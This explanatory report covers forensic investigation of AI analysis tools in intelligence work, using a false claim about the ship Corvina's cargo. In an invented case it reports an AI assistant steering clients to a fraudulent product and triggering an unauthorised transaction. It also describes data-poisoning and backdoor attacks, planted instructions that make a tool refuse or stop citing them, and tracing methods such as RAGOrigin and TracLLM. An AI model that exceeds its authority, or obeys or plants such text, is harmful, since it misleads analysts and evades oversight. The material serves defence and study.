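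### Where a hidden behaviour came from

Inspection may reveal a hidden behaviour without revealing who or what caused it. Suppose probes and matched questions both show that a model exaggerates threats from one country's ships. An adversary may have slanted its training text, or the developer's reviewers may have preferred alarming reports without noticing the pattern. Either process would produce the behaviour by changing the model's parameters.

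*The Truth Was Never Gone* compared the internal states of models that had learned to deceive because training rewarded it with those of models following instructions to deceive. The states seemed to differ at first, but the difference did not reappear when the researchers compared similarly behaving models from other families. The study did not include models that an outsider had poisoned, but it gives little reason to expect that a probe could identify them.

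The training data is a better place to look. Schneider and Breitinger (2020), in *Towards AI Forensics*, consider confirmed incidents whose perpetrator and motive are unknown, and ask whether an AI system caused them and why. They argue that training data alone may be enough to suggest malicious intent. For the *Corvina*, a few hundred similar documents from one obscure publisher would suggest that someone planted them, since that many can be enough to create a backdoor in the models researchers have tested. If the developer's records showed reviewers consistently rating alarming answers higher, ordinary training would be the likelier explanation, though investigators would still have to check that none of those reviewers was working for someone else.

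## Records an agency must keep to find the cause

An investigator might ask the same tool the original question about the *Corvina* three weeks later and get the answer "dairy equipment". The new answer would show very little about what caused the false one. The port may have corrected the manifest, the agency may have rebuilt its search index, the seller may have replaced the model, or the model may have been guessing both times. To find the cause, investigators have to restore what the model received when it gave the false answer and run the same version of the model on it. They can do this only if someone saved that input and recorded the model version at the time.

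### What to save for each answer

| What to save | What investigators can learn from it |
|---|---|
| The full context, including the tool's built-in instructions | Whether any record stated the false claim |
| The identifier, version and hash of each record in the context | Whether the stored record has changed since, and which original to compare it with |
| The databases the tool searched, and the date of each one's last update | Whether the tool missed a database or used old data |
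| The exact model version | Which model to test |
| The settings, such as temperature | How much the answers should vary by chance |
| Calls to other software, and the results | Whether a claim came from outside the store, such as from a live web page |
| The analyst's edits and every later pass through AI | Whether a model or a person introduced the claim |

The tool should save the model's context word for word, along with the identifiers of the retrieved documents. The identifiers alone are not enough, because the software may have passed the model only one paragraph of a report or cut off the end of a manifest to make it fit. Investigators need the identifiers to trace a passage to the whole document and its provenance.

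The model may not produce the same sentence again even from an exact copy of the context, so investigators should run it on that copy many times, as in the repetition test for hallucination.

A log of the context also leaves out any record the tool never fetched. If a tool had answered from the target database used for the Minab strike, a list of the databases it searched would have shown that it had not searched the one holding the 2019 note about the school.

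In the case of the Chinese ship, the second AI pass formatted the finding. A log of that pass alone would show the nuclear components already in the context, so the model would appear to have reformatted a genuine finding. The mistake, or the bad record behind it, would be in the log of the first pass. Each log entry therefore needs a link to any earlier AI output that the analyst pasted in.

### Who can examine what

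What investigators can find out depends on their access to the system. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes three levels of access. White-box investigators have the model's weights (parameters) and training data, as the developer does. Grey-box investigators have the logs, instructions and document store, like a company that has built a tool on someone else's model. Black-box investigators see only inputs and outputs, which is usually all a regulator has at first.

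The researchers illustrate this with an invented case. A financial advice firm runs an AI assistant on another company's model. Over several weeks the assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product, and eventually triggers an unauthorised transaction. The model's developer links the behaviour, with high confidence, to poisoned examples in the fine-tuning data. The firm shows that a suspect entry in its document store does not reproduce the behaviour on its own, which gives it medium confidence about what happened on its side. The regulator builds an imitation of the model and shows that the harmful advice is systematic, but cannot tell whether the cause lies in the model or in its inputs. It then learns that the developer has already updated the model.

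An agency that rents a commercial model is in the same position as the firm. One that runs a freely downloadable model on its own computers has the weights but usually not the training data. Dehghantanha and Homayoun acknowledge that real access is often a mixture like this. Outsiders investigating the Chinese ship have less information than the regulator, because no public account gives the analyst's question or the chatbot's answer in full.

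White-box access does not guarantee high confidence. A developer can estimate which training examples influenced an answer, or compare the weights with those of a clean model, but the researchers treat such results as indicators, not proof of a cause. In the auditing game that Taylor and colleagues ran, auditors who could examine the models' internal states misjudged four out of five models. The developer also has an interest in the result, since planted data may embarrass it less than a flaw in its own training.

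Dehghantanha and Homayoun also want investigators to consider the possibility that a working model produced a harmful answer without any attack. They call their workflow "a first scaffold, not a validated standard" because nobody has evaluated it on a collection of real investigations. Canada's signals intelligence agency, the Communications Security Establishment, helped fund the research, but the paper's views are the researchers' own.

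### What disappears first

Investigators of ordinary computer break-ins collect the shortest-lived evidence first, for example by copying a computer's memory before its disks. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose collecting evidence from AI systems in a similar order.

| Evidence | What happens to it |
|---|---|
| Memory of the chips that run the model | The next request may overwrite it |
| The context | It usually disappears with the request, unless the tool logs it |
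| Messages in transit to and from other software | They are lost unless someone is already recording the traffic |
| Working memory of the server | Experts can recover it in principle, but current forensic software handles it poorly |
| Logs of requests and answers | They survive if the operator had switched logging on |
| The document store | It changes whenever someone adds, removes or reindexes documents |
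| Records of an AI agent's actions, and its saved memory | They survive if the software keeps them |
| The model's weights | They are stable, but often only the developer has them |
| The training data and its history | They are the most stable, but the developer usually keeps them |

The researchers conclude that the evidence that best explains an incident is often the hardest for its victims to get. The context may be gone within seconds, and the training data, often the best evidence of poisoning, belongs to the developer. This conclusion is based on how the systems work, and nobody has measured how often it holds. An agency can solve the first problem by logging every context, which is enough to show whether a record contained the false claim, but logging won't give it the developer's training data.

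The list leaves out originals outside the system, such as the port's own web page. A port can overwrite a page within a day, and then investigators have nothing to compare the stored copy with. An agency should therefore keep each page as it was collected, before any software converts or translates it.

After someone notices a false answer, the agency should first block the tool from using the bad record behind it, then copy the store and the logs, and only then clean up. Deleting the record first would destroy evidence about where it came from and what else arrived with it.

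### What hashes and signatures prove

If the hash of the *Corvina*'s manifest today matches the hash in the log, the manifest is the same one that the tool retrieved. If even one character has changed, the two hashes will almost certainly differ. A mismatch does not show who made the change or which version is right, and it can also result from converting the file to another format. An intruder who can rewrite both the manifest and its saved hash will leave no mismatch, so the hashes, like the write logs, belong on a separate system.

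A hash also can't show what happened to data before the hash was calculated. *AI Data Security* (2025), which NSA wrote with the FBI, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partners in Australia, New Zealand and Britain, describes two attacks that illustrate this limit. Some training datasets are lists of web addresses, and an adversary who buys an expired address can replace the content there. For one dataset, buying enough addresses could cost as little as $60. The substitution is easy to detect if whoever compiled the list included a hash of each item. In the other attack, someone adds false text to Wikipedia shortly before it publishes one of its twice-monthly copies, so that other editors can't remove the text in time. A hash of that copy will always match, because the false text was already there when the hash was calculated.

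A digital signature adds evidence of who vouched for a record. The signer's software combines the record's hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the result. A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key signed this exact record, but not that the record is true. A port's signature on a manifest would be valid even if a clerk had chosen the wrong goods code, or if an adversary had bribed the clerk or stolen the key. NSA and its partners recommend signing the original data and having everyone who revises it sign the revision. Investigators would then know whom to ask about each change.

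A dataset version history adds a new entry for each change instead of overwriting the old data. Investigators could use it to restore the data as it was on the afternoon of the false answer, and might see that the *Corvina*'s manifest had arrived from a shipping site two days earlier. The NSA guidance recommends a signed history that people can add to but can't delete from. Such a history proves when a record arrived and what happened to it afterwards. But a forgery that arrives through a normal feed gets the same kind of entry as a genuine manifest. The guidance also notes that operators may need to delete old material, and investigators can't restore a deleted version.

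Content credentials are signed records attached to a photograph or other media file that list its origin and edits. They help show whether the file is authentic, but not whether its content is true. If an adversary's agent photographs a forged cargo list, the credentials can correctly record an unedited picture from a real camera. Missing credentials are weak evidence of forgery, since many honest sources don't use them.

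Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for model-version attestation, a capability they describe as missing. It is a verifiable, timestamped link between an answer and the exact model version, settings, retrieved data and software that produced it. An agency that runs its own model can come close by hashing the weights and signing a log entry for each answer. An agency that rents a model usually has only the version name that the seller reports, which it cannot check. If the seller signed a statement with each answer, the agency would still have to trust the seller. Even perfect attestation would prove only which model answered, not whether that model was poisoned.

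### What US rules require

The NSA guidance is only advice. CISA "encouraged" federal agencies, defence companies and operators of critical infrastructure to review it in *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025). The guidance recommends logging the path that data takes through an AI system, but none of its ten general practices mentions saving the full context of each answer. It also suggests that a slow decline in accuracy is more likely to be drift and an abrupt one more likely to be an attack, but an adversary who corrupted the data slowly would defeat this test.

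American intelligence agencies also have binding rules about sources, which ODNI issues as Intelligence Community Directives. Two of the most important, 203 and 206, date from January 2015, according to the Federation of American Scientists' list *Intelligence Community Directives*. Neither mentions AI. Directive 203, *Analytic Standards*, tells analysts to identify the sources and methods behind their judgements and to distinguish intelligence from their own assumptions. When they describe the quality of a source, they can consider factors such as "possible denial and deception".

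Directive 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, comes closer to requiring a source for each generated sentence. Analysts must add an endnote whenever they cite a source directly or a specific part of the analysis depends on one. The endnote must let readers find the source and should refer to the most original version available. A report under this directive that claims the *Corvina* is carrying centrifuge parts therefore needs an endnote to the manifest or whatever else supports the claim, even if a model wrote the sentence.

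However, the directive covers only the types of finished report that agencies have listed, so a chatbot's answer on an analyst's screen needs no endnotes. An agency can also send out an urgent report without full sourcing, for example during a time-sensitive military operation, if it reissues the report with the sources within 30 days. Sailors could board a ship and leave long before then. It is unclear from public accounts whether the report on the Chinese ship fell under the directive.

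An endnote does not prove that the model used the source, so investigators need the log to check. An analyst may have found a supporting document afterwards, or the model may have attached a real citation to a claim that the document does not contain.

A newer standard, which ODNI signed in December 2024, covers public and commercial information. Federal News Network reports that it includes instructions for citing generative AI. According to a summary by Pangea Research, analysts treat an AI tool as a source and give readers enough detail to judge its contribution. If a data company did not create the data it sells, the citation should name the original owner and describe any changes. But internal research databases, which may include an analytic tool's data store, need no formal citations, and investigators would most need to know where the records in that store came from.

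Citing an AI tool does not necessarily make its answer reproducible. *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT*, Mason's blog post for the data company Babel Street, reproduces the standard's sample description of a generative AI source. The sample includes the platform's name and the prompt, but not the model version, the settings or the documents the model received. A reader who repeated the prompt a year later could get a different answer.

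ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (Directive 505, January 2025) requires agencies to keep data traceable between a tool's inputs and its outputs "to the maximum extent practicable". Where relevant, agencies must design tools so that analysts can follow directives 203 and 206. Agencies must also track each model's provenance, list their models in a central registry, and audit their AI systems periodically. They must tell recipients when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, unless secrecy or operations prevent it. These rules would help an investigation, but they do not specify what a log must contain or require every generated sentence to carry its sources.

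Most of the directive does not apply to free public chatbots that agencies have not modified, as long as staff use them lawfully. Most of it would therefore not apply to an analyst who asked such a chatbot about a ship's public record, although this is a common way to pick up a planted web page. The exemption presumably would not apply to an analyst who pasted classified intercepts into it, because that would break other rules.

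These rules may change. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives*, an archived official list, includes all three directives but notes that the policies are "under review". Congress has also passed a law that requires intelligence agencies to have policies on audit documentation, outside companies' tools and synthetic training data, according to the summary in PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §3334m*. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief calls for community-wide standards for AI in analysis and describes the current ones as "rooted in the analog text era". That description fits directives 203 and 206, which were written for reports that people compose from documents they have read.

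### Obstacles to complete records

Agencies that cannot see a commercial model's training data can ask for assurances about it. NSA and its partners advise buyers to consider requiring a formal certificate that a model is free from known compromised data. Because the certificate covers only known compromises, a developer that never looked for planted text could honestly sign one. The guidance calls filtering at the scale of the web a "best-effort endeavor". RAND's *Data Provenance* lists another option, a machine-learning bill of materials, which is an inventory of a model's datasets and components. It can show that a developer used Common Crawl, but probably not which pages about the *Corvina* were in it. An agency would learn more if its contract required the developer to keep every model version and its training data for several years, and to let an investigator with a security clearance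 search them.

Secrecy can also hide an agency's own records from its investigators. Agencies keep their most sensitive sources in compartments, which only named people can enter. An investigator outside the compartment may see that an answer used a certain record but be unable to open it. In finished reports, Directive 206 lets authors leave details out of an endnote to keep its classification down, provided that readers with the right access can still find the source. An agency could appoint one investigator with access to every compartment involved, or ask each compartment's owner to answer narrow questions, such as whether the record mentions centrifuges and whether anyone has edited it since March. The second approach reveals less of the source, but the owner may have made the mistake and would then be investigating itself.

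Text takes up little storage space. Suppose 10,000 analysts each ask 50 questions a day for 250 days a year, and each context takes up 400 kilobytes, or roughly 70,000 words. Saving every context in full would take 50 terabytes a year, which fits on a few large hard drives. Satellite images and intercepted audio need much more space, but the agency can store each file once and refer to it by its hash.

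Saving a model's activations for every answer would be impractical. For a context of about 100,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes, a model with 80 layers and 8,000 activations per layer for each token would produce 128 gigabytes of activations at two bytes each. Investigators who have the weights and the saved context can recompute the activations with tiny differences. If the model is rented, they can do this only if the seller has kept that version and agrees to help.

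Directive 206 sets a minimum of one year for keeping copies of sources that change or disappear, such as web pages, and longer for some reports that are meant to stay valid. The outdated record behind the Minab strike had been wrong for about eight years. If the first sign of a planted record is a failed operation two years later, an agency that kept its copies for only the minimum period may have nothing left to examine.

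A complete log would also be among the most valuable things an intruder could steal, because it would combine analysts' questions, secret records from many sources and the agency's conclusions. The November 2026 breach, by contrast, exposed only unclassified information, according to officials. Under directive 505, if a tool could reveal the secret data it has processed, its output normally takes the highest classification of any of that data. Many of the people who might need to investigate an answer would therefore not be cleared to read the log.

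One compromise is to leave the records in their compartments and log only the question, the answer, and the identifier, version and hash of each passage. Someone who stole this log would see the questions and answers but not the underlying reports. Investigators could rebuild the context by requesting each passage from its owner, but only if the owners keep every version for as long as the log exists.

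A thief could guess the contents of a short record, such as a manifest that reads "separators, 40 crates", then hash the guess and check whether the result appears in the log. The agency can prevent this by including a secret key in the hash calculation and storing the key separately.

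## Tracing an output to the records behind it

If an agency saved the context of the false answer about the *Corvina*, investigators can read it and look for the claim. Reading may be enough for three short records, but it is much harder with fifty passages, where one names the ship's owner and another lists what that owner sells. Tracing methods measure how much each record contributed to the answer, so investigators know which records to check first.

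### Removing one record at a time

The simplest method is to delete one record from the context and see how much less likely the original answer becomes. The model does not have to write a new answer for this. Investigators feed it the old one and read off the probability it gives to each word. Adding up the logarithms of these probabilities gives the answer's log-probability, and the score of a record is the fall in that figure:

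removal score = ln p(answer with all records) − ln p(answer without this record)

Suppose the model gives the answer about centrifuge parts a probability of 0.90 when a forged manifest is in the context and 0.01 when it is not. The forgery's score is ln 0.90 − ln 0.01 = 4.50. Deleting an unrelated weather report leaves the probability at 0.90, so it scores zero.

Deleting records one at a time fails to identify the source when two records contain the same falsehood. Suppose the context holds three records. A and B are copies of the forged manifest from two shipping sites, and C is the port's berth schedule, which doesn't mention cargo. If investigators delete either copy of the manifest, the model still finds the claim in the other. All three records score zero, and the investigators might conclude that the model made up the centrifuge parts. Honest errors can cause the same problem, since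 one clerk's mistake often ends up in several databases.

In *TracLLM*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) tested removal by planting five false texts for each question, most of which could produce the wrong answer alone. Removal found only 24% to 34% of the planted texts, depending on the set of questions.

If two records share a falsehood, deleting both together would expose them. But investigators don't know in advance how many records share it, so they may have to test many combinations. Fifty records can form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three.

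### Sharing the credit between records

Shapley values solve this problem by testing each record in combination with others. They come from game theory, where they divide a payoff fairly among players who earned it together. In tracing, the records are the players and the false answer is the payoff.

Imagine adding the three records to an empty context one at a time. The false answer appears as soon as the context contains A or B. There are six possible orders:

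| Order in which investigators add the records | Record that first produces the false answer |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | A |
| A, C, B | A |
| B, A, C | B |
| B, C, A | B |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | B |

A record's Shapley value is the share of orders in which it brings about the false answer. A and B get one half each and C gets zero. The general formula gives the same result:

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

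Here n is the number of records, S is a set of records that does not include record i, |S| is its size, and the sum runs over all such sets. In this example, v is 1 if the model gives the false answer from the set and 0 otherwise. For record A, the empty set contributes 1/3 and the set containing only C contributes 1/6, for a total of 1/2. The sets that contain B contribute nothing, because the model already gives the false answer without A.

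Two records can also score one half each because the model needs both to reach a false answer. Suppose one record correctly states that the *Corvina*'s whole cargo comes from a certain factory, and another falsely states that the factory makes only centrifuge parts. Both get the same score, although only the second is false. Investigators need simpler tests as well to tell this situation from the previous one.

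| Test | Either record is enough | The model needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Delete one record | The false answer remains | The false answer disappears |
| Show the model one record alone | The false answer appears | The false answer does not appear |
| Shapley value of each record | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The main drawback is the amount of computation, because fifty records form about a quadrillion different sets. In practice, researchers try a random sample of orderings of the records, but even 20 orderings of fifty records require about 1,000 calculations for one answer. Copies also dilute the scores. If ten sites carry the forged manifest, each copy gets only one tenth of the score, so investigators should group identical records before comparing them.

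### Judging each record with a model

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, avoid these calculations by having a language model judge each record. Given a question and the wrong answer it produced, their system, RAGForensics, retrieves the five records that best match the question. The model then judges, one record at a time, whether each is meant to induce that answer, regardless of whether the answer is true. RAGForensics sets aside the records that the model flags and retrieves more until the model has cleared five. Without this repeated search, planted records further down the list could take the place of those deleted from the top.

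The researchers tested RAGForensics on three public question sets: Natural Questions (real Google searches), MS MARCO (real Bing searches) and HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts from Wikipedia). They planted five texts for each question, using three attack methods, and collected 50 wrong answers for each method on each question set. RAGForensics missed at most 3.2% of the planted texts and wrongly flagged between 0.4% and 2.7% of the genuine ones. It remained effective when the researchers planted 40 texts per question, and when the planted texts claimed to lead to the correct answer.

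*Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025), a later study by many of the same researchers, found that RAGForensics often fails against attacks that try to make a tool refuse to answer, for example by hiding instructions to the model in a document. On Natural Questions and HotpotQA, RAGForensics missed between 54% and 87% of the texts planted in such attacks, because the instructions also misled the model judging them. An adversary who wanted to keep analysts from learning about the *Corvina* might use this kind of attack.

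### Scoring the records near the question

The later study introduces a replacement, RAGOrigin, which does not rely on a model's yes-or-no verdict. It first decides how much of the store to examine. It ranks the records by how well they match the question, divides them into blocks of five, and has a model answer the question from each block in turn. It stops when half of the blocks it has tried do not produce the false answer. If planted records fill only the first block, RAGOrigin stops after two blocks, with ten records to examine.

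RAGOrigin then measures three things about each record:

- how closely the record matches the question, according to the tool's own search software
- how probable the wording of the question becomes when a small stand-in model has read the record
- how probable the wrong answer becomes when the stand-in model has read only that record and the question

RAGOrigin makes the three figures comparable by subtracting from each the average for all the records under examination and dividing by the standard deviation. It then averages the three results. A forged manifest with results of 1.2, 0.9 and 1.5 would score 1.2. The port's berth schedule might get 0.4, −0.2 and −1.1, for a score of −0.3, because it mentions the ship but gives no reason to expect centrifuge parts. A standard clustering method then splits the records into a high-scoring and a low-scoring group, and RAGOrigin labels the high-scoring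 group as poisoned.

Zhang and colleagues tested RAGOrigin on five question sets, with stores of 2.7 million to 8.8 million texts, and nine attack methods. It missed at most about 1% of planted texts, including those meant to make the tool refuse to answer, and wrongly flagged at most 3% of genuine ones. Each search took about two seconds on a machine with eight high-end graphics processors and cost no more than $0.0004 in commercial model fees. RAGOrigin also did well when the researchers attacked it with full knowledge of how it works. But they designed both these attacks and the method, and an adversary might think of an attack they did not.

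RAGOrigin's results also stayed about the same when the researchers added ten relevant texts per question to the store after the wrong answer and before the search for its source. Deleting the planted text would be a more serious change, because the search would have nothing to find unless the agency had saved a copy of the store.

These results may be too optimistic for intelligence work. In several of the attacks, the planted texts begin with the question itself or something very close to it so that the search software will find them. Two of RAGOrigin's three measures give higher scores to texts closer to the question, so these planted texts stand out. A forged manifest written to fool people would look like any other manifest, so it may not stand out this way.

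### Tracing in long contexts

TracLLM reduces the computation needed for Shapley values by searching in groups. Suppose the tool's context holds 200 passages and investigators want the five most important ones. TracLLM divides the passages into eight groups of 25, scores each group and keeps the best five. It then splits those groups in half, scores the halves and keeps the best five, repeating until each group is a single passage.

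It scores each group by showing the model the group alone, by removing the group, and by estimating its Shapley value from 20 random orders, then keeps the highest score. It changes the Shapley calculation to average only the largest 20% of a group's gains. Otherwise a record that completes a chain of reasoning would get a low score, because it adds nothing in orders where the other records it depends on are still missing.

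Wang and colleagues tested TracLLM with an 8-billion-parameter model and 50 retrieved passages per question, using the same three question sets as RAGForensics.

| Method | Planted texts found | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | 24% to 34% | 19 to 33 seconds |
| Each text alone | 76% to 87% | about 2 seconds |
| Shapley values from 20 random orders | 76% to 89% | 206 to 304 seconds |
| TracLLM | 79% to 89% | 96 to 144 seconds |

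Showing the model each text alone did almost as well as TracLLM in a fraction of the time, because most of the planted texts could produce the false answer on their own. But when the researchers split a falsehood between two texts that the model had to combine, this method found 36% of the planted texts, compared with TracLLM's 91%. Investigators could sensibly try each record alone first, which is quick, and use TracLLM if no single record produces the false answer.

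Another option that takes little compute is to ask a model which passages led to the answer. With the more powerful GPT-4o, this found 78% to 88% of planted texts. The figure fell to between 37% and 55% when the planted texts included an instruction not to cite them. An adversary can therefore use a planted text to influence which sources a model reports.

TracLLM returns as many passages as investigators ask for, even if fewer are responsible. When the researchers planted one text per question and asked for five passages, it found the planted text 92% of the time, but about four of the five passages it returned had not been planted, so a person still has to examine them. In a separate test with three planted texts per question, deleting the five returned passages reduced how often the model gave the planted answer from 39–68% to 7–19%. Some of the remaining errors were not due to the attack,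 since the model gave the same wrong answers 5–17% of the time when nothing was planted.

*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses a different signal, the model's attention weights. As a language model processes text, it calculates weights that determine how much each word (or piece of a word) affects its representation of another. If the weights linking the answer to one passage are high, that passage probably influenced the answer.

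A plain average of these weights works badly because most words in a passage carry little information, so AttnTrace averages only the highest weights in each passage. The average also works badly when several passages support the same answer, because the model's attention is spread among them and each looks less important. Removing passages to test their importance has a similar problem. AttnTrace therefore repeats the calculation on random selections of passages, in which those supporting the same answer are less likely to appear together, and averages the results.

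In a test on HotpotQA where planted instructions told the model what to answer, AttnTrace found 95% of the planted texts and TracLLM found 80%. AttnTrace took about ten seconds per answer, while TracLLM took more than 100. AttnTrace needs access to the model's internal calculations, so an agency that rents its model has to use a freely downloadable one as a stand-in. The result shows which passages the stand-in relied on, and the agency's own model may have relied on different ones.

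### Comparing the results

| Method | What investigators need | Planted texts missed | Genuine texts wrongly named | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGForensics | The store and a model to act as judge | 0% to 3.2%, but 54% to 87% in attacks meant to make the tool refuse | 0.4% to 2.7% of genuine texts | Similar to RAGOrigin |
| RAGOrigin | The store, the search software and a small open model | At most about 1% | At most 3% of genuine texts | About 2 seconds |
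| TracLLM | The context and the model, preferably with its probabilities | 11% to 21% | 11% to 22% of the texts it named | 96 to 144 seconds |
| AttnTrace | The context and an open model | 5% | 5% of the texts it named | About 10 seconds |

The false-alarm rates are not directly comparable, because the first two rows give them as a share of all genuine texts and the last two as a share of the texts named. If five of TracLLM's 50 passages were planted and 22% of the five it named were genuine, it wrongly named about 1.1 of the 45 genuine passages, or 2.4%. By that measure, TracLLM is about as accurate as the first two methods. Its higher rate of missed texts is a weakness in these tests, but it had a harder task, with 50 passages in the context instead of five.

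The AttnTrace figures come from planted instructions, while the TracLLM figures in the table come from planted false facts. The times also come from different hardware.

ContextCite, an older method, reruns a model on many random selections of passages and estimates each passage's effect from the results. On the same question set and type of attack, it missed 17% of planted texts in the TracLLM study and 33% in the RAGOrigin study. A difference of a few percentage points between methods from different papers is therefore weak evidence that one is better. An agency choosing between them should plant false records in a copy of its own store and test all the methods on that copy.

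### Errors that nobody planted

A tracing method can flag records even when nobody has planted any. RAGOrigin's clustering step, for example, divides the records into a high-scoring and a low-scoring group unless they all score the same. If the tool hallucinated the centrifuge parts after reading a genuine manifest that listed "separators", the manifest would probably land in the high-scoring group and RAGOrigin would label it poisoned.

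Zhang and colleagues therefore propose a check to run before RAGOrigin. Investigators ask the question again without the retrieved records, as in the tests for hallucination. If the model gives the same wrong answer, they attribute the error to the model and not to the store. The researchers tested the check on 100 errors from each question set, all of which had occurred without an attack, and it correctly identified 97% of them. They give no figure for how often it mistakes a real attack for a model error.

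The check is less useful for a question about one freighter's cargo, because the model probably has no answer of its own to repeat. The result would then point to poisoned records, although the cause could be a clerk's error, a garbled translation or a misreading of "separators". The check would also misclassify a falsehood planted in the model's training text as an ordinary model error.

RAGForensics comes with a different check, in which investigators delete the records it flagged and ask the same question again. If the wrong answer remains, they conclude that no attack caused it. This conclusion depends on RAGForensics having found every planted record. In the attacks where it missed most of them, the wrong answer would often remain, and investigators would wrongly rule out an attack.

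Both checks should ask the question several times, as in the repetition test.

### False reports that remove good records

These methods start when somebody reports that an answer is wrong, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary could exploit this. Suppose the tool correctly identifies the *Corvina*'s cargo as dairy equipment, and someone reports this as an error. RAGOrigin would search for the records that make "dairy equipment" more likely and find the port's genuine manifest. If the agency deleted whatever RAGOrigin identified, it would lose its best evidence about the cargo, and the only manifest left might be a forged one planted earlier.

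The researchers assume users report errors honestly, and they recommend that a person verify each case. Anyone can press the feedback button on a public chatbot, but in an intelligence agency an adversary would need an insider or a stolen account. However, an honest analyst who is wrongly convinced that the ship is carrying weapons could do the same damage by reporting the correct answer as a mistake.

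An agency can limit the harm by blocking suspect records first and deleting them only after someone has compared each one with its original. It should also log who reported each error. If several reports from one account all led to the removal of one port's records, that would be a reason to investigate the account.

### Tracing a claim to the training data

If the model gives the false answer without being given any records, investigators have to look in its training data. Early work mostly studied models much smaller than today's chatbots, such as image classifiers. Poison Forensics, a method from 2022, grouped similar training examples and repeatedly discarded the groups that did not contribute to the error. It does not transfer well to document stores. When Zhang and colleagues adapted it to Natural Questions, it wrongly flagged 44% to 50% of genuine texts in the attacks that planted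 a specific answer.

The most direct test for one training document is to train the model again without it and see whether the false answer disappears. For a large model this is far too expensive. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate the result without any retraining:

influence = −∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L

Here f is the log-probability of the false answer, and ∇f is how f changes with a small change in each of the model's parameters. L is the model's error on the training document, and ∇L is how that error changes with each parameter. H, the Hessian, describes how the error over the whole training set curves around the model's current parameters. Its inverse, H⁻¹, converts the effect of one document's gradient into the change in the parameters once training converges.

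The score estimates how much more likely the false answer would become if the document counted for slightly more in training. In a model with a single parameter, if ∇f is 2, H is 4 and ∇L is −3, the score is −2 × ¼ × (−3) = 1.5. The positive sign means the document pushed the model towards the false answer, while a negative score would mean it pushed the model away.

H has one row and one column for every parameter, so storing it for a model with 8 billion parameters would take 256 million terabytes at four bytes per number. Researchers therefore use approximations, such as treating each layer separately, which make the calculation possible for models with billions of parameters. They also need ∇L for every document they score. Scoring an entire training set would mean running all of it through the model again, so investigators normally have to draw up a shortlist first.

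| What investigators have | What they can do |
|---|---|
| A model they fine-tuned themselves on a small set of documents | Repeat the fine-tuning without the suspect documents and compare the answers |
| A downloadable model with published training data | Search the data for the ship, its owner and its port, then estimate the influence of the documents they find |
| A downloadable model without its training data | Test whether it can complete suspect documents from memory, as DFRLab did with Llama and Russian propaganda |
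| A rented model | Ask the developer to search |

A text search finds only documents that share words with the false answer, but Tian and Rizoiu showed that planted facts can also cause errors that no document states. Influence scores could in principle link such errors to the planted documents, because they measure a document's effect on the model rather than its wording.

Influence scores estimate the effect of giving one document slightly more or less weight, so they are least reliable for the large changes investigators care about. If an adversary planted 250 similar documents, each might have only a small effect, like the two copies of the manifest in the removal test, and the scores may misjudge the effect of deleting all 250. A cluster of similar documents from one publisher, all with positive scores, is therefore better evidence of poisoning than one document with a high score.

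Tools that trace outputs to retrieved text do not yet fill this gap. Wang and colleagues left extending TracLLM to pretraining data for future work. The RAGOrigin paper left out methods that need a model's parameters or gradients, because operators of commercial models often cannot get them.

### What tracing can and cannot prove

All four methods for retrieved records assume that investigators already know the answer is wrong. If applied to a correct answer, they would identify the records that support it, which Wang and colleagues list as another use for TracLLM. A record is therefore not shown to be false just because a tracing tool identifies it. Investigators first have to establish what the *Corvina* was carrying.

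The tests also favoured a particular kind of falsehood. Researchers wrote or generated planted texts aimed at public questions with known answers, and put them among genuine texts that mostly contradicted them or were unrelated. By contrast, an intelligence store may hold dozens of reports on the same ship that copy from one another, with no agreed right answer.

The studies measured whether a method could separate planted texts from genuine ones, but not whether it could tell a forged manifest from one containing a clerk's honest mistake. Two documents with the same words would get the same score.

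In 2024, Google's AI search summaries told users to add glue to pizza sauce to stop the cheese sliding off. The advice came from a joke posted on Reddit, and TracLLM can identify this comment as the text responsible. An analyst can't tell from TracLLM's score that the author was joking, and a saboteur's post could have received the same score.

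## Checking a claim against independent sources and models

Tracing can lead investigators to the manifest behind the claim about the *Corvina*, but they need evidence from other sources to tell whether the manifest is wrong. An analyst might point out that nine other reports also mention centrifuge parts. How much those reports add depends on whether each could be wrong independently of the others.

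Suppose a port clerk picks the wrong goods code on one manifest in a hundred. If a clerk at another port opens the crates and writes a new list, with the same error rate, both will be wrong about only one ship in about 10,000. But if the second clerk copies the first clerk's list, both will be wrong about one ship in a hundred, so the copy provides no extra evidence.

### Counting effective sources

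Most sources fall somewhere between these two cases. The correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0 if one source's mistakes reveal nothing about another's, and 1 if the sources always make the same mistakes. A standard formula from survey statistics converts n correlated sources into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten reports with a correlation of 0.8 count as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.8) = 10 / 8.2, or about 1.2 independent reports.

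*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the effective number of sources. If each source's error has variance v, the average of n independent sources has variance v/n. A correlation of ρ between the errors multiplies this variance by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, because the errors cancel less. The effective number is the number of independent sources whose average would have the same variance as the average of the correlated sources.

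| Correlation | 3 reports count as | 10 reports count as | 100 reports count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

However many reports come in, the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.8 the ceiling is 1.25.

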